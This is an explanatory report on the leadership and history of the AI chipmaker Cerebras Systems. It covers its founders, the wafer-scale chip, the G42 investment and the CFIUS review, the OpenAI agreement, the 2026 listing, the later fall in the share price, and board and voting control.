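# Leadership of Cerebras Systems: founders, board, the G42 review and the road to the stock market

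## The founders and the company they built, 2015 to 2022

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs processors for artificial intelligence. Chipmakers normally print many chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut it up. Cerebras keeps the wafer whole as one very large processor, the Wafer-Scale Engine (WSE). Customers use it for training (building an AI model from data) and increasingly for inference (running the finished model to produce answers). They either buy computers built around the chip or rent computing time from Cerebras. The company held its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public, in May 2026 and trades on Nasdaq. Its core revenue, the company's own adjusted measure, was $230.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras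 Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). Under standard accounting, revenue was $210.8 million, according to *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Cerebras still loses money on its operations, but it has a $26 billion backlog of orders, much of it from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and has recently signed Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Microsoft.

### Five colleagues from SeaMicro

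Andrew D. Feldman, Gary Lauterbach, Sean Lie, Michael James and Jean-Philippe Fricker founded Cerebras, and a letter from them opens the final prospectus that share buyers received in May 2026. All five had worked at SeaMicro, which Feldman and Lauterbach started in 2007 to build denser servers that used less power. SeaMicro had about 80 employees. In 2009 it won $9.3 million from the US Department of Energy, which Converge Digest's *AMD to Acquire SeaMicro for Low Power* describes as the department's largest grant to a server company. The chipmaker AMD (2012) completed its purchase of SeaMicro on 23 March 2012 and put the price at about $334 million, net of the cash it took over. An old company biography, Cerebras' *Andrew Feldman*, gives $357 million; the difference may be SeaMicro's own cash.

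Feldman is the businessman of the group. He studied economics and political science at Stanford, then took an MBA there. Yung (2024) reports in *Cerebras*, a profile for Contrary Research, that Feldman founded his first company, in Ethernet networking, during the MBA and sold it a year later for $280 million. He worked in marketing and corporate development at Riverstone Networks, a maker of network switches, from 2000 to 2003, and in marketing and product management at Force10 Networks until the end of 2006. He led SeaMicro from November 2007 until its sale to AMD, where he stayed as a corporate vice-president until June 2014. He has been chief executive of Cerebras since April 2016.

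Cerebras's prospectus describes two legal cases that arose from Feldman's time at Riverstone. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, named him as one of six defendants in a civil action, *SEC v. Pereira*. The SEC alleged, among other things, that he had negotiated, reviewed, approved or otherwise known about sales in 2001 and 2002 that Riverstone accounted for improperly, and that he had aided and abetted the company in violating securities laws. Feldman settled in 2008 without admitting or denying the allegations. He accepted a permanent injunction against violating federal securities laws and agreed to pay $289,507 plus interest. The Justice Department brought a criminal case over the same alleged facts. In December 2007, the month after he became chief executive of SeaMicro, he pleaded guilty to one count of circumventing a company's accounting controls.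 He received three years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

Before a company can sell shares to the public, it must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the SEC, where investors can read about its finances, its risks and the people who run it. The prospectus is the final version for buyers. Cerebras submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) to the SEC as a confidential draft on 17 June 2024, almost two years before its shares began to trade.

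Lauterbach had the longest record in chip design. He had been chief architect of the UltraSPARC III and IV processors at Sun Microsystems, then chief technology officer of SeaMicro and, after the sale, of AMD's server business. He held the same post at Cerebras. An undated company page, Cerebras' *Gary Lauterbach*, still gives him that title, but Lie has held it since April 2022. In September 2024, Yung listed Lauterbach as retired. It is unclear whether he left the company when Lie took over or stayed on for a while in another role.

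Lie, who has two degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed microprocessors at AMD from 2004 to 2008. He then became SeaMicro's lead hardware architect for the chip that connected its servers, and returned to AMD when it bought the company. He was chief hardware architect of Cerebras before he succeeded Lauterbach. James was SeaMicro's lead software architect, responsible for the software that ran across its many processors, and became chief software architect of Cerebras. Fricker, an electrical engineer from the Swiss university EPFL, had also worked at Riverstone. According to his AMLD conference biography, *Jean-Philippe Fricker*, he designed three generations of SeaMicro's systems and then worked at DSSD, a storage start-up, before becoming chief system architect of Cerebras.

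SeaMicro's machines depended on a "fabric", the internal network that joins many small processors into one server. Lie, James and Fricker had each built part of such a system, so they knew from experience what it takes to move data between chips.

Four of the five founders probably still work at Cerebras. Feldman and Lie certainly do, since Cerebras (2026) quoted both when it launched its newest system in August 2026. The evidence is weaker for James and Fricker. The Org's *Michael James*, an undated profile, gives his title as chief architect of advanced technologies. Zonebourse's *Jean-Philippe Fricker*, a page on a French financial site, lists him as active, but it also dates his start to January 2015, before the founders had settled on a company. The prospectus does not list either man as an executive officer.

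### Why use the whole wafer

The five reunited in late 2015. According to Yung, they wrote on a whiteboard that they wanted to work together again and build something that would earn a place in the Computer History Museum. They settled on AI after reading the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images on a screen. They were struck that there seemed to be almost no limit to how much data and computing power one could put into a larger and better model.

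In their letter, the founders describe two bets, that AI would need its own kind of processor and that adapting an existing design would not be enough. Both bets rested on their view that AI is limited by communication, meaning the movement of data between memory and the cores that calculate, and between cores. They argue that graphics, by contrast, is limited by how many calculations a chip can do in parallel, and mobile phones by power.

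Inference is the easiest place to see this. A language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the hardware has to move all of the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory to the cores. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Each token depends on the one before it, so the hardware cannot produce the next hundred side by side. For a single user, this sets a rough ceiling:

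tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

According to Cerebras, Nvidia's B200, a package of two GPU chips, can move about 8 terabytes of data a second between memory and cores. That allows about 57 passes a second through a model of this size.

The bottleneck in a GPU is the connection to its main memory, which sits outside the processor. Data moves thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips according to the founders, and more than a hundred times faster according to Yung. The remedy is to put the memory on the same chip as the cores. An ordinary chip is too small for that, so the chip has to be larger, and a wafer is the largest piece of silicon that a chip factory handles.

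The third generation, the WSE-3 of 2024, measures 46,225 square millimetres, a square about 21.5 centimetres on a side. It has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, and can move 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) a second between the two. Cerebras advertises it as 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 chip, but the B200 package contains two such chips, and the WSE-3 is about 29 times larger than the whole package. Cerebras does use the whole package when it compares bandwidth, where the ratio is 2,625 to one. The WSE-3 Turbo, a faster version from August 2026, has the same area, core count and memory.

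A model too large for one wafer still requires communication between wafers. The 70-billion-weight model in the example takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least four wafers with 44 gigabytes each. GPU operators can also spread a model over many chips and pool their bandwidth. The advantage in practice is therefore large, but much smaller than 2,625 to one. In April 2026 Cerebras said its systems ran leading open models at up to 15 times the speed of GPU systems, based on a comparison of its own measurements with an outside benchmark.

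### Defects, power, packaging and cooling

Others had tried to build very large chips and failed. According to Yung, the founders sought out people who had worked at Trilogy Systems, which raised more than $200 million in the 1980s to build a chip 2.5 inches on a side. At the time, the industry could reliably make quarter-inch chips. The founders also asked people in the military and intelligence who had worked on large chips, and those people said a much larger one was impossible.

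The best-known obstacle is defects. Every wafer has some, scattered more or less at random, so a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If there are on average *D* defects per square centimetre, the chance that a chip of area *A* has none is roughly e^(−*DA*). With an illustrative *D* of 0.1, a chip of 8.4 square centimetres, about the largest anyone made before Cerebras, has a 43% chance of having no defects. A chip of 462 square centimetres would have 46 defects on average and about a one in 10^20 chance of having none, so a manufacturer that discarded every flawed chip would never have one to sell.

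Cerebras designed a chip that works despite manufacturing flaws. The wafer carries spare building blocks. Faulty blocks are shut down and connections route around them, so the working blocks still form a complete processor. Losing a few dozen of the chip's 900,000 cores hardly matters. Makers of memory chips had long used the same technique, but Cerebras believes nobody had used it to build processors. Factories print a wafer's circuits in separate, unconnected regions, so Cerebras also developed a way to add wiring across the gaps during manufacture.

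The physical problems were less familiar. Silicon and the materials around it expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can crack a wafer the size of a dinner plate. Power has to reach the whole surface without melting the board underneath, and coolant flowing across the wafer may be warm before it reaches the far side. "We failed for a long time", the founders write of this period. Cerebras developed packaging that tolerates the expansion and a system that spreads power and water cooling evenly over the wafer. It sells the chip only as part of a complete computer, the CS series.

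### Few buyers before 2023

By late 2016 the company had raised more than $25 million, and it drew its first 20 to 30 employees from SeaMicro. It showed the first WSE in 2019 and, by the founders' account, delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022. Its few early customers included Argonne National Laboratory, which used the machines for cancer research, and the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Revenue in 2022 was $24.6 million, with a gross margin of 12%, which left about $3 million to cover research, sales and other expenses. In 2024 Yung put the price of a system at $1.5 million or more; at $1.5 million each, about sixteen systems would account for all of the 2022 revenue. Also in 2022, the Computer History Museum put the second-generation chip on display, so the founders had achieved what they wrote on the whiteboard well before they had much of a business.

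The founders blame the timing. AI was still unproven, they write, few people knew how to train a model, and GPUs were not yet the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis was more critical of the product. Its *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please*, published just before the IPO, says that until about six months earlier the firm had thought the chip's technical weaknesses too serious to overcome. It adds that the industry had for years overlooked the chip's speed in favour of total throughput. A GPU can use one pass through a model's weights to serve many people at once, which produces a great deal of text in total but makes each person wait longer. Cerebras began to offer inference on its systems only in August 2024, so its early customers were not buying the fast answers that OpenAI now pays for. Bad timing is part of the explanation, but probably not all of it.

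With sales this small, Cerebras came to depend on a single large customer, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that also agreed to invest in it. The investment and the sales were subject to separate US government controls, and approval under one did not count as approval under the other. G42's purchase of Cerebras shares was a matter for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments in American companies for risks to national security. Shipping Cerebras machines to Abu Dhabi was a matter for the Commerce Department, which issues export licences and decides whether a company may send controlled products, such as advanced AI chips, to a given country or buyer.

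## G42, the first filing and the national security review, 2023 to 2025

G42 sells AI, cloud computing and data analysis to governments and large companies. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of the country's president. Its chief executive is Peng Xiao. Cerebras' *Dilution* (2024), part of the September 2024 filing, lists G42's owners as of June 2024. Two are part of Abu Dhabi's ruling establishment: Mubadala, which invests for the government, and a company in the Royal Group, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. Three are American: Microsoft, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the investment office of the Dalio family. The Kai Foundation, registered in Abu Dhabi, is the sixth.

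American politicians worried more about China than about Abu Dhabi. G42 had close ties with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. To get Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment cleared in 2024, G42 had to drop Huawei and sign a national security agreement with the US, according to AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025). It also promised to sell all its Chinese investments, according to EnterpriseAM. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, said he was "glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies", NBC Miami reported. Suspicion persisted, and Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras may postpone IPO as US government investigates potential AI tech transfer* attributes the review of the Cerebras deal to fear that G42 could pass American AI technology on to China.

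### What G42 bought

G42 owned a small stake in Cerebras before becoming a large customer. In November 2021 a G42 affiliate paid about $40.0 million, or $27.74 a share, for roughly 1% of the company. G42 bought cloud computing time in the second quarter of 2023. In the third quarter it ordered a supercomputer, with data centre space and staff to run it, and in the fourth quarter two more.

The supercomputers G42 bought are called Condor Galaxy. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* describes the Condor Galaxy Cloud as G42's property and one of the channels through which Cerebras sold computing time to others, so G42 was a reseller as well as a buyer. The two companies also trained a large Arabic language model together. According to Cerebras' *Risk Factors* (2024), every system G42 had bought or ordered by September 2024 was or would be in the United States, so none needed an export licence.

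These orders made Cerebras a larger company. The dollar figures for 2023 and the first half of 2024 come from the September 2024 filing. Those for all of 2024 are the company's revenue for the year multiplied by the 85% share it later reported.

| Period | Total revenue | From G42 | G42's share | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7 million | $65.1 million | 83% | $13.6 million |
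| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | $119.1 million | 87% | $17.3 million |
| All of 2024 | $290.3 million | about $247 million | 85% | about $44 million |

Cerebras reported that revenue grew by 220% in 2023. All of that growth came from G42, because revenue from other customers was $13.6 million, well below the company's total of $24.6 million in 2022. Sales to other customers rose from about $5 million in the first half of 2023 to $17.3 million in the first half of 2024, but were still small.

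G42 also financed the production of the machines. In May 2024 it paid Cerebras $300 million in advance to pass on to suppliers. If G42 then placed no orders, Cerebras would have to return any unspent money and hand over the parts it had bought. Cerebras's operations used $79.0 million of cash in 2023 and brought in $311.8 million in the first half of 2024, nearly all of it from the prepayment.

In a further, much larger agreement that month, G42 promised that it or others would buy about $1.43 billion of systems and services, 18 times Cerebras's revenue in 2023, and pay for them before the end of February 2025. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, took on $350 million of this commitment in September 2024 and paid immediately. Any outside buyer would have to house its machines in data centres that G42 leased and pay G42 to run them.

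In return, Cerebras made price commitments until the end of 2025. It had already given G42 a larger discount on hardware for a high-volume order, which it cites as one reason its gross margin fell from 50.5% in the first half of 2023 to 41.1% in the first half of 2024.

### The $335 million share deal

In May 2024, G42 agreed to buy 22,851,296 new Cerebras shares by 15 April 2025 at $14.66 each, for a total of $335.0 million. The share price was 47% below what G42 had paid in 2021. At the May 2026 IPO price of $185, the same shares would have been worth $4.23 billion, or 12.6 times as much.

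The deal also gave G42 an option to buy more shares at a 17.5% discount. To qualify, G42 or a buyer acting at its direction had to place a single order for more than $500 million of computers, beyond the $1.43 billion already promised. G42 could then spend a tenth of the order's value on shares. The terms covered orders of up to $5 billion in total, so G42 could have spent between $50 million and $500 million. The discount applied to the average market price over 30 days or, before a listing, to the price in the latest sale of preferred stock to outside investors. The option would lapse if no qualifying order was placed by the end of 2025.

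The main purchase, of 22.9 million new shares, would have given G42 roughly 15% of Cerebras's shares, before counting staff options and any shares sold in the offering. This estimate adds the new shares to the roughly 83 million preferred and 47 million common shares Cerebras had in the first half of 2024. Press reports described the stake as more than 5%, which was correct but understated its size.

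### What CFIUS could review

The size of the stake matters because US law lets CFIUS review any deal that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. That power does not cover a buyer that takes 10% or less of the votes purely as a passive investment.

Since a law of 2018, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technologies, a category that includes many products under export control. For such a stake to count, the investor must gain at least one of the following:

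- a seat on the board, a right to attend its meetings as an observer, or a right to nominate a director;
- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a part in decisions about the technology, other than by voting its shares.

Cerebras and G42 voluntarily notified CFIUS of a sale of voting shares, then changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares. They argued that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over non-voting shares, and in September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice.

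Cerebras seems to have introduced non-voting shares late in the process. On 29 August 2024 it sent the SEC a confidential draft whose cover offered only "common stock", with no class specified (Cerebras, 2024). The public filing a month later divided the stock into Class A, with one vote a share, and Class N, with none, and reserved 22,851,296 Class N shares for G42. Cerebras and G42 had also rewritten their share purchase agreement in September.

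Their argument had a weak point, because holders could convert Class N shares into voting Class A shares whenever they chose, and G42 had promised only to wait until 31 July 2025, three and a half months after the last date for the purchase. Under CFIUS's regulations, when an investor buys something that can turn into voting shares, the committee considers how soon that could happen, whether the investor controls the conversion, and whether the resulting rights are already clear. On all three points, G42's shares looked much like voting shares with a short delay. An investor without a vote may also still see technical information or have a role in decisions.

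Companies need approval from CFIUS to withdraw a notice, and the committee can also review a deal for which nobody has filed one. In March 2025, six months after the withdrawal request, the committee was still considering whether to grant it, according to AGBI.

CFIUS was reviewing G42's investment in Cerebras, but most of G42's access to the company's technology came from its purchases as a customer. It owned the supercomputers, sold time on them and trained models with Cerebras engineers. Blocking the investment would have kept G42 from gaining influence over the company and whatever inside knowledge a large shareholder can obtain, but it would not by itself have stopped any of those activities. If the main fear was that China might get to use the machines or learn how they worked, the customer relationship was the bigger risk.

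### From a postponed roadshow to clearance

Cerebras filed publicly at the end of September 2024 and planned to begin its roadshow, a series of meetings with investors, in October. The review was still unfinished then. GovConExec, citing Reuters, reported that Cerebras expected CFIUS to approve the stake but that the timing could alter its plans. If the roadshow had gone ahead before the review ended, investors would have had to value Cerebras without knowing whether $335 million of new capital would arrive or whether the government would object to the company's main customer as a shareholder.

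By March 2025, some reports blamed the new Trump administration for the delay. The Treasury chairs CFIUS, and the post of assistant secretary for investment security, who oversees the reviews, was still unfilled. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that the controversy predated the election, since the companies had switched to non-voting shares and asked to withdraw their notice in September 2024. The vacancy may well have added weeks or months in 2025, but it cannot explain why the case was still open when the old administration left office in January.

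On 31 March 2025 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS (Bloomberg Law, *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO*, 2025). Feldman thanked the leaders of G42 and the UAE for their commitment to American AI companies.

The terms on which the case ended are unclear. The wording would fit an unconditional approval, an approval with conditions, or CFIUS accepting that it had no jurisdiction over non-voting shares. CFIUS can require a security agreement as a condition of approval, such as one that denies an investor access to technical information. Details of individual cases are confidential by law, so the absence of published conditions is weak evidence that there were none.

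### A private round replaces the listing

After the review ended, Cerebras raised money privately instead of updating its filing and going public. At the end of September 2025 it announced its Series G round, in which investors put in $1.1 billion at a valuation of $8.1 billion. It withdrew the filing a few days later, on 3 October, according to Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025).

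Feldman said that Cerebras still meant to go public and had withdrawn the filing to update it, because the business had changed. *Cerebras Withdraws IPO to Revise Prospectus*, a short news summary that reports his explanation, lists the company's growing cloud business among the changes. The company's figures support his explanation. The prospectus had not changed since September 2024, and its latest results were for June of that year. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 alone was $135.7 million, nearly as much as in the whole first half of 2024. The prospectus also described a share sale to G42 due by April 2025.

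An outdated prospectus does not fully explain the withdrawal, because a company can amend a filing without withdrawing it. The private round probably mattered at least as much. Renaissance Capital had estimated that the offering would raise $800 million, and EnterpriseAM cited a Bloomberg report of up to $1 billion at a valuation of $7 billion to $8 billion. The private round raised more than either estimate, at a slightly higher valuation, so Cerebras had no urgent need to sell shares to the public.

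Press accounts gave more weight to G42. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025), drawing on Reuters, linked the delay in going public to the G42 connection. This is right for October 2024 to March 2025, but it explains the withdrawal poorly because clearance had come six months earlier. By October 2025, the review's effect was indirect. It had stopped Cerebras from listing on its original timetable, and by the time the review ended, the company had grown beyond what its prospectus described and found another source of capital.

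### What became of G42's shares

On 22 December 2025 Semafor reported that G42 no longer appeared on the list of investors in Cerebras. Two holdings have to be accounted for: the 1% stake of 2021 and the $335 million purchase.

G42 almost certainly never completed the $335 million purchase. If it had done so before a listing, it would have received preferred shares. Cerebras valued all its preferred stock at $722.8 million in June 2024 and $1,933.3 million at the end of 2025. The Series G round accounts for $1,100 million of the roughly $1,211 million increase, and the remaining $111 million is far too little to include G42's purchase. G42 can't have bought Class N shares instead, since the final prospectus shows that none were outstanding at the end of 2025.

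The cancelled deal probably affected the company's profits as well. When a company promises to sell shares later at a fixed price and the shares then become more valuable, accountants treat the promise as a debt, called a forward contract liability. If a share is worth $30 and the company must sell it for $14.66, the promise costs the company $15.34. The company revalues the debt each time it draws up accounts and books any increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the business. If the promise ends without a sale, the debt disappears and the company books a gain.

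In Cerebras' *Dilution* (2026), the corresponding part of its second filing, the company reports a loss of $401.3 million on such a liability in 2024 and a gain of $363.3 million when it was extinguished in 2025. The evidence that this was the promise to G42 is circumstantial but strong:

- The first loss on it, $30.3 million, fell in the first half of 2024, and G42 signed its agreement in May of that year.
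- Cerebras reported a net profit of $309.5 million for the second quarter of 2025 despite an operating loss of $57.2 million, so the gain must belong to that quarter. G42's deadline of 15 April 2025 fell in the same quarter.
- Spread over 22.9 million shares, the gain comes to about $15.90 each. Added to the agreed $14.66, it implies a value of about $30.56 a share, which is reasonable for a company whose valuation was rising quickly.

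The loss was $38 million larger than the gain. Other investors were parties to the same purchase agreement, and shares promised to them may account for the difference.

These entries make the company's results for both years misleading at first sight. Cerebras went from a net loss of $481.6 million in 2024 to a net profit of $237.8 million in 2025, even though its operating loss grew from $101.4 million to $145.9 million. Without the gain on the liability, it would have lost money again in 2025.

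It is harder to explain why G42 gave up the shares. CFIUS had finished two weeks before the deadline, and if the estimate above is right, the shares were worth about twice the agreed price. G42 had committed to buy the shares and did not just hold an option, so either the two companies agreed to drop the deal or some condition in it failed. Giving up the stake may have helped resolve the "open issues", which would also explain why Cerebras could announce a clean result. This is a guess, and a commercial bargain between the two companies is also possible.

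Cerebras's existing shareholders gained from the outcome. They kept the stake that G42 would have bought for $335 million, and Cerebras later sold new shares at far higher prices.

The absence of G42's 2021 stake from the investor list suggests that G42 had sold it by December 2025, though it is unclear when and to whom. That month, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, for 1,857,516 Class N shares at one cent each. G42 used it in full in January 2026. Cerebras gave it a second warrant in April 2026, for 1,655,975 shares on the same terms, which G42 used at once. G42 paid about $35,000 in total for shares worth $650 million at the offering price. Cerebras treats fully vested customer warrants as a reduction in the revenue it earns from those customers, so the warrants are in effect a discount paid in stock.

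G42 therefore became a shareholder again, with about 15% as many shares as it had agreed to buy in 2024. It received 3,513,491 Class N shares from its two warrants, out of the 3,682,000 that Cerebras (2026) reported as outstanding on 17 June 2026.

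## The second filing, the listing and who controls the company, December 2025 to December 2026

When Cerebras withdrew its first filing in October 2025, most of its revenue still came from Abu Dhabi. In December it signed an agreement with OpenAI worth more than $20 billion, about 40 times its revenue for the year. Four months later it filed again to go public.

### The OpenAI agreement

OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity. The industry measures large computing orders by the electricity the machines draw. Under the terms in its final prospectus, Cerebras will install the machines in stages from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI will use each stage for three or four years and can extend that to five. It can also buy more, up to 2,000 megawatts in total, for installation by the end of 2030. The two companies plan to design future OpenAI models and Cerebras hardware to suit each other.

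In January 2026 OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to expand production and data centres. Cerebras will repay it over three years, starting once it has delivered the first 250 megawatts, and may pay in computing capacity or hardware instead of cash. If Cerebras misses its delivery dates, OpenAI can end part or all of the agreement. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance at once. Cerebras had $701.7 million in cash and cash equivalents at the end of 2025, so it would have struggled to repay the loan after spending it, but the share sale in May 2026 removed most of this risk.

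OpenAI also received a warrant for up to 33,445,026 non-voting Class N shares at a thousandth of a cent each. It gains the right to buy them in three parts:

- 4,459,337 shares in January 2026, when the loan arrived;
- 5,574,171 shares once Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, based on a 30-day average share price, or once OpenAI has made certain payments, whichever comes first;
- 23,411,518 shares in stages as Cerebras delivers capacity, and the full number only if OpenAI buys all 2,000 megawatts.

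A market value of $40 billion is about $179 a share. Cerebras traded well above that in its first months on the market, so OpenAI has probably earned the second part already.

In return for OpenAI's money, Cerebras also agreed not to sell certain products and services to certain named competitors of OpenAI, or to collaborate with them. The prospectus does not identify these competitors. The restriction probably matters most for rival AI developers, which are the other natural buyers of very fast inference. Cerebras has still made deals with the big cloud companies. Amazon Web Services signed a binding term sheet in March 2026 and will put Cerebras machines in its own data centres, and agreements with Oracle and Microsoft followed. Amazon's term sheet also has an exclusivity provision and promises Amazon a warrant for up to 2,696,678 shares at $100 each.

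Cerebras still depended heavily on two Abu Dhabi customers in 2025, which is why it needed a customer like OpenAI. Revenue rose 76% to $510.0 million, but the company made an operating loss of $145.9 million. Its net profit came from the one-off accounting gain on the cancelled share promise. MBZUAI accounted for 62% of revenue, or about $316 million, and G42 for 24%, or about $122 million. All other customers together brought in about $71 million. G42 alone had accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024, so the combined Abu Dhabi share, now 86%, hardly changed. MBZUAI and G42 are also related parties to each other under accounting rules, so the shift from one to the other did little to spread the risk.

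Investors paid $36.23 a share in the private round of September 2025. In January and February 2026, after the OpenAI agreement, they put in another $1.0 billion at $89.02 a share. Sacra's *cerebras systems* gives the valuation as $23 billion.

### The listing and the fall in the share price

Cerebras filed its new registration statement on 17 April 2026. On 13 May it priced 30 million shares at $185 each, for $5.55 billion. Cerebras (2026) later put the total raised at $6.4 billion, which would match the banks running the offering using their option to buy a further 4.5 million shares. All the shares were new, so the money went to the company, not to earlier investors.

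Trading began on 14 May, and the shares closed that day at $311.07, 68% above the offering price. At the offering price, the venture capital firm Benchmark's stake was worth about $3.2 billion, 12 times the $268 million it had invested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026).

Cerebras reported its first results as a public company on 23 June. Core revenue had grown 92% to $191.3 million and the net loss had narrowed to $14 million, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*. Wheatley's *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report* (2026) reports that the shares fell anyway. In August the company was still worth nearly $50 billion, according to *Cerebras早期投资人加盟Mayfield 专注AI芯片赛道* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. The steepest decline came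 after September.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Approximate market value |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May, offering price | $185.00 | $41.4 billion |
| 14 May, first close | $311.07 | $69.6 billion |
| 29 September, sale by an executive | $204.04 | $45.7 billion |
| About 30 September, implied by a fund's holding | $178 | $39.8 billion |
| 20 November, close | $82.67 | $18.5 billion |

The shares appear to have first fallen below the offering price at the very end of September or in early October, based on the September prices in Johansen's *Insider Selling* (2026), which covers a sale by the chief operating officer, and Rich's *Brighton Jones LLC Makes New Investment in Cerebras Systems Inc. $CBRS* (2026). From 21 October to 20 November they never traded above $119.31, according to Earnings Feed's *CBRS*.

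The market values in the table are based on about 223.8 million shares. Cerebras' *Form S-8 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 30.0 million Class A, 185.6 million Class B and 3.7 million Class N shares on 13 May, and the table adds the banks' extra 4.5 million. The count excludes staff options, unvested awards and OpenAI's warrant, so the number of shares has probably grown since. At $82.67, the shares were 55% below the offering price and 73% below the first day's closing price. They were also below the $89.02 that private investors had paid at the start of the year.

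One likely cause of the decline is the growing supply of shares for sale. Lock-up agreements had barred existing holders from selling at first, then released their shares in stages. By the end of October, up to about 171 million shares had become available for sale, five times as many as Cerebras sold in the offering. Three batches of up to 19.4 million shares each were released on 30 September, 14 October and 28 October, during the steepest fall. But Cerebras had published this timetable in May, so buyers could have allowed for it from the start, and the releases are unlikely to account for the whole decline.

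Weak sales do not explain it either. In August Cerebras (2026) forecast core revenue of $880 million to $890 million for the year, and in November it raised the forecast to between $940 million and $960 million. It expected $310 million to $330 million in the fourth quarter, while analysts had predicted $271.2 million. Its target for 2027 was three times the 2026 figure, or nearly $2.9 billion. The Chinese newspaper 证券时报, in *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), also reports that Oracle will start offering services built on Cerebras's technology in 2027. Feldman told CNBC that revenue from the Microsoft deal could begin in the first quarter of that year, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026).

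Profitability was the weaker part of the third-quarter results. Cerebras lost $0.67 a share, when analysts had expected a loss of $0.14. 24/7 Wall St. attributes much of the difference to $155.1 million of share-based pay and $36.4 million of customer warrants, neither of which uses cash. The gross margin, which 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) reports as 20% against an expected 35.7%, is more worrying. Cloud revenue rose 265% to $141.9 million, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. Cerebras has to pay for data centres before it earns income from renting out the machines in them, so fast growth in its cloud business can hold down margins for some time.

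Investors initially cared more about the forecasts, and Wheatley reported that the shares jumped 17% on the results. The gain did not last, and on 20 November the price was within a dollar of its one-month low. At the start of December, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a multiyear collaboration that will combine Nvidia's processors and inference software with the Wafer-Scale Engine to run AI agents faster.

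### Executives and directors

Cerebras has two executive officers besides Feldman and Lie. Robert Komin has been chief financial officer since March 2024, a few months before the first confidential filing. From 2015 to 2020 he was chief financial officer of Sunrun, a home solar company, and the Cerebras director Steve Vassallo sat on Sunrun's board for most of that time. Dhiraj Mallick joined from Intel in 2018 to run engineering and operations, and became chief operating officer in September 2023. Before Intel he was a corporate vice-president at AMD, where he overlapped with Feldman and Lie. In September 2026 he sold half his shares for $80.8 million.

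The board had six members at the time of the listing:

| Director | Since | Background | Role on the board | Term ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Feldman | 2016 | Co-founder | Chairman | 2027 |
| Paul Auvil | 2024 | Former finance chief of VMware and Proofpoint | Chairs the audit committee | 2027 |
| Eric Vishria | 2016 | General partner at Benchmark | Lead independent director | 2028 |
| Steve Vassallo | 2016 | General partner at Foundation Capital | Chairs the nominating committee | 2028 |
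| Elena Donio | April 2026 | Former executive at Twilio and Concur | Chairs the compensation committee | 2029 |
| Lior Susan | 2023 | Founder of Eclipse | Sits on two committees | 2029 |

Two directors, Glenda Dorchak and Thomas Lantzsch, stepped down in April 2026, the month of the public filing. Cerebras let part of Dorchak's options and all of Lantzsch's share awards vest early. Donio joined the same month.

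Partners of the three venture firms that led Cerebras's first funding round now hold half of the board seats. They count as independent under Nasdaq's rules, which mainly concern whether a director works for the company or does business with it. They are independent of Feldman, but their firms have billions of dollars at stake and may want to sell when the founders do not. Auvil and Donio are the only directors who are neither executives nor partners in a large shareholder, although Auvil spent six months at Benchmark in 2006 and 2007.

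Auvil's post matters more than usual because Cerebras disclosed before the listing that it had found material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws that could let significant errors into its accounts. The company's chairman and chief executive was also convicted years ago of circumventing such controls at another company.

### Who has the votes

The 2024 filing described only one class of voting shares. In 2026 Cerebras converted existing holders' shares into new Class B shares with 20 votes each, while buyers in the offering received Class A shares with one vote each.

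About 185.3 million Class B shares carry 3,706 million votes, and the 30 million Class A shares in the basic offering carry 30 million. Class B therefore has 99.2% of the votes, and the public, which bought about 14% of the company, has 0.8%. The banks' extra 4.5 million shares barely change this split.

Within Class B, however, the votes are widely spread. The percentages below include shares that Feldman and Lie could acquire by exercising options.

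| Holder | Share of votes after the offering |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | 10.9% |
| Benchmark | 9.4% |
| Foundation Capital | 8.2% |
| Eclipse | 7.2% |
| Alpha Wave | 6.5% |
| Andrew Feldman | 5.4% |
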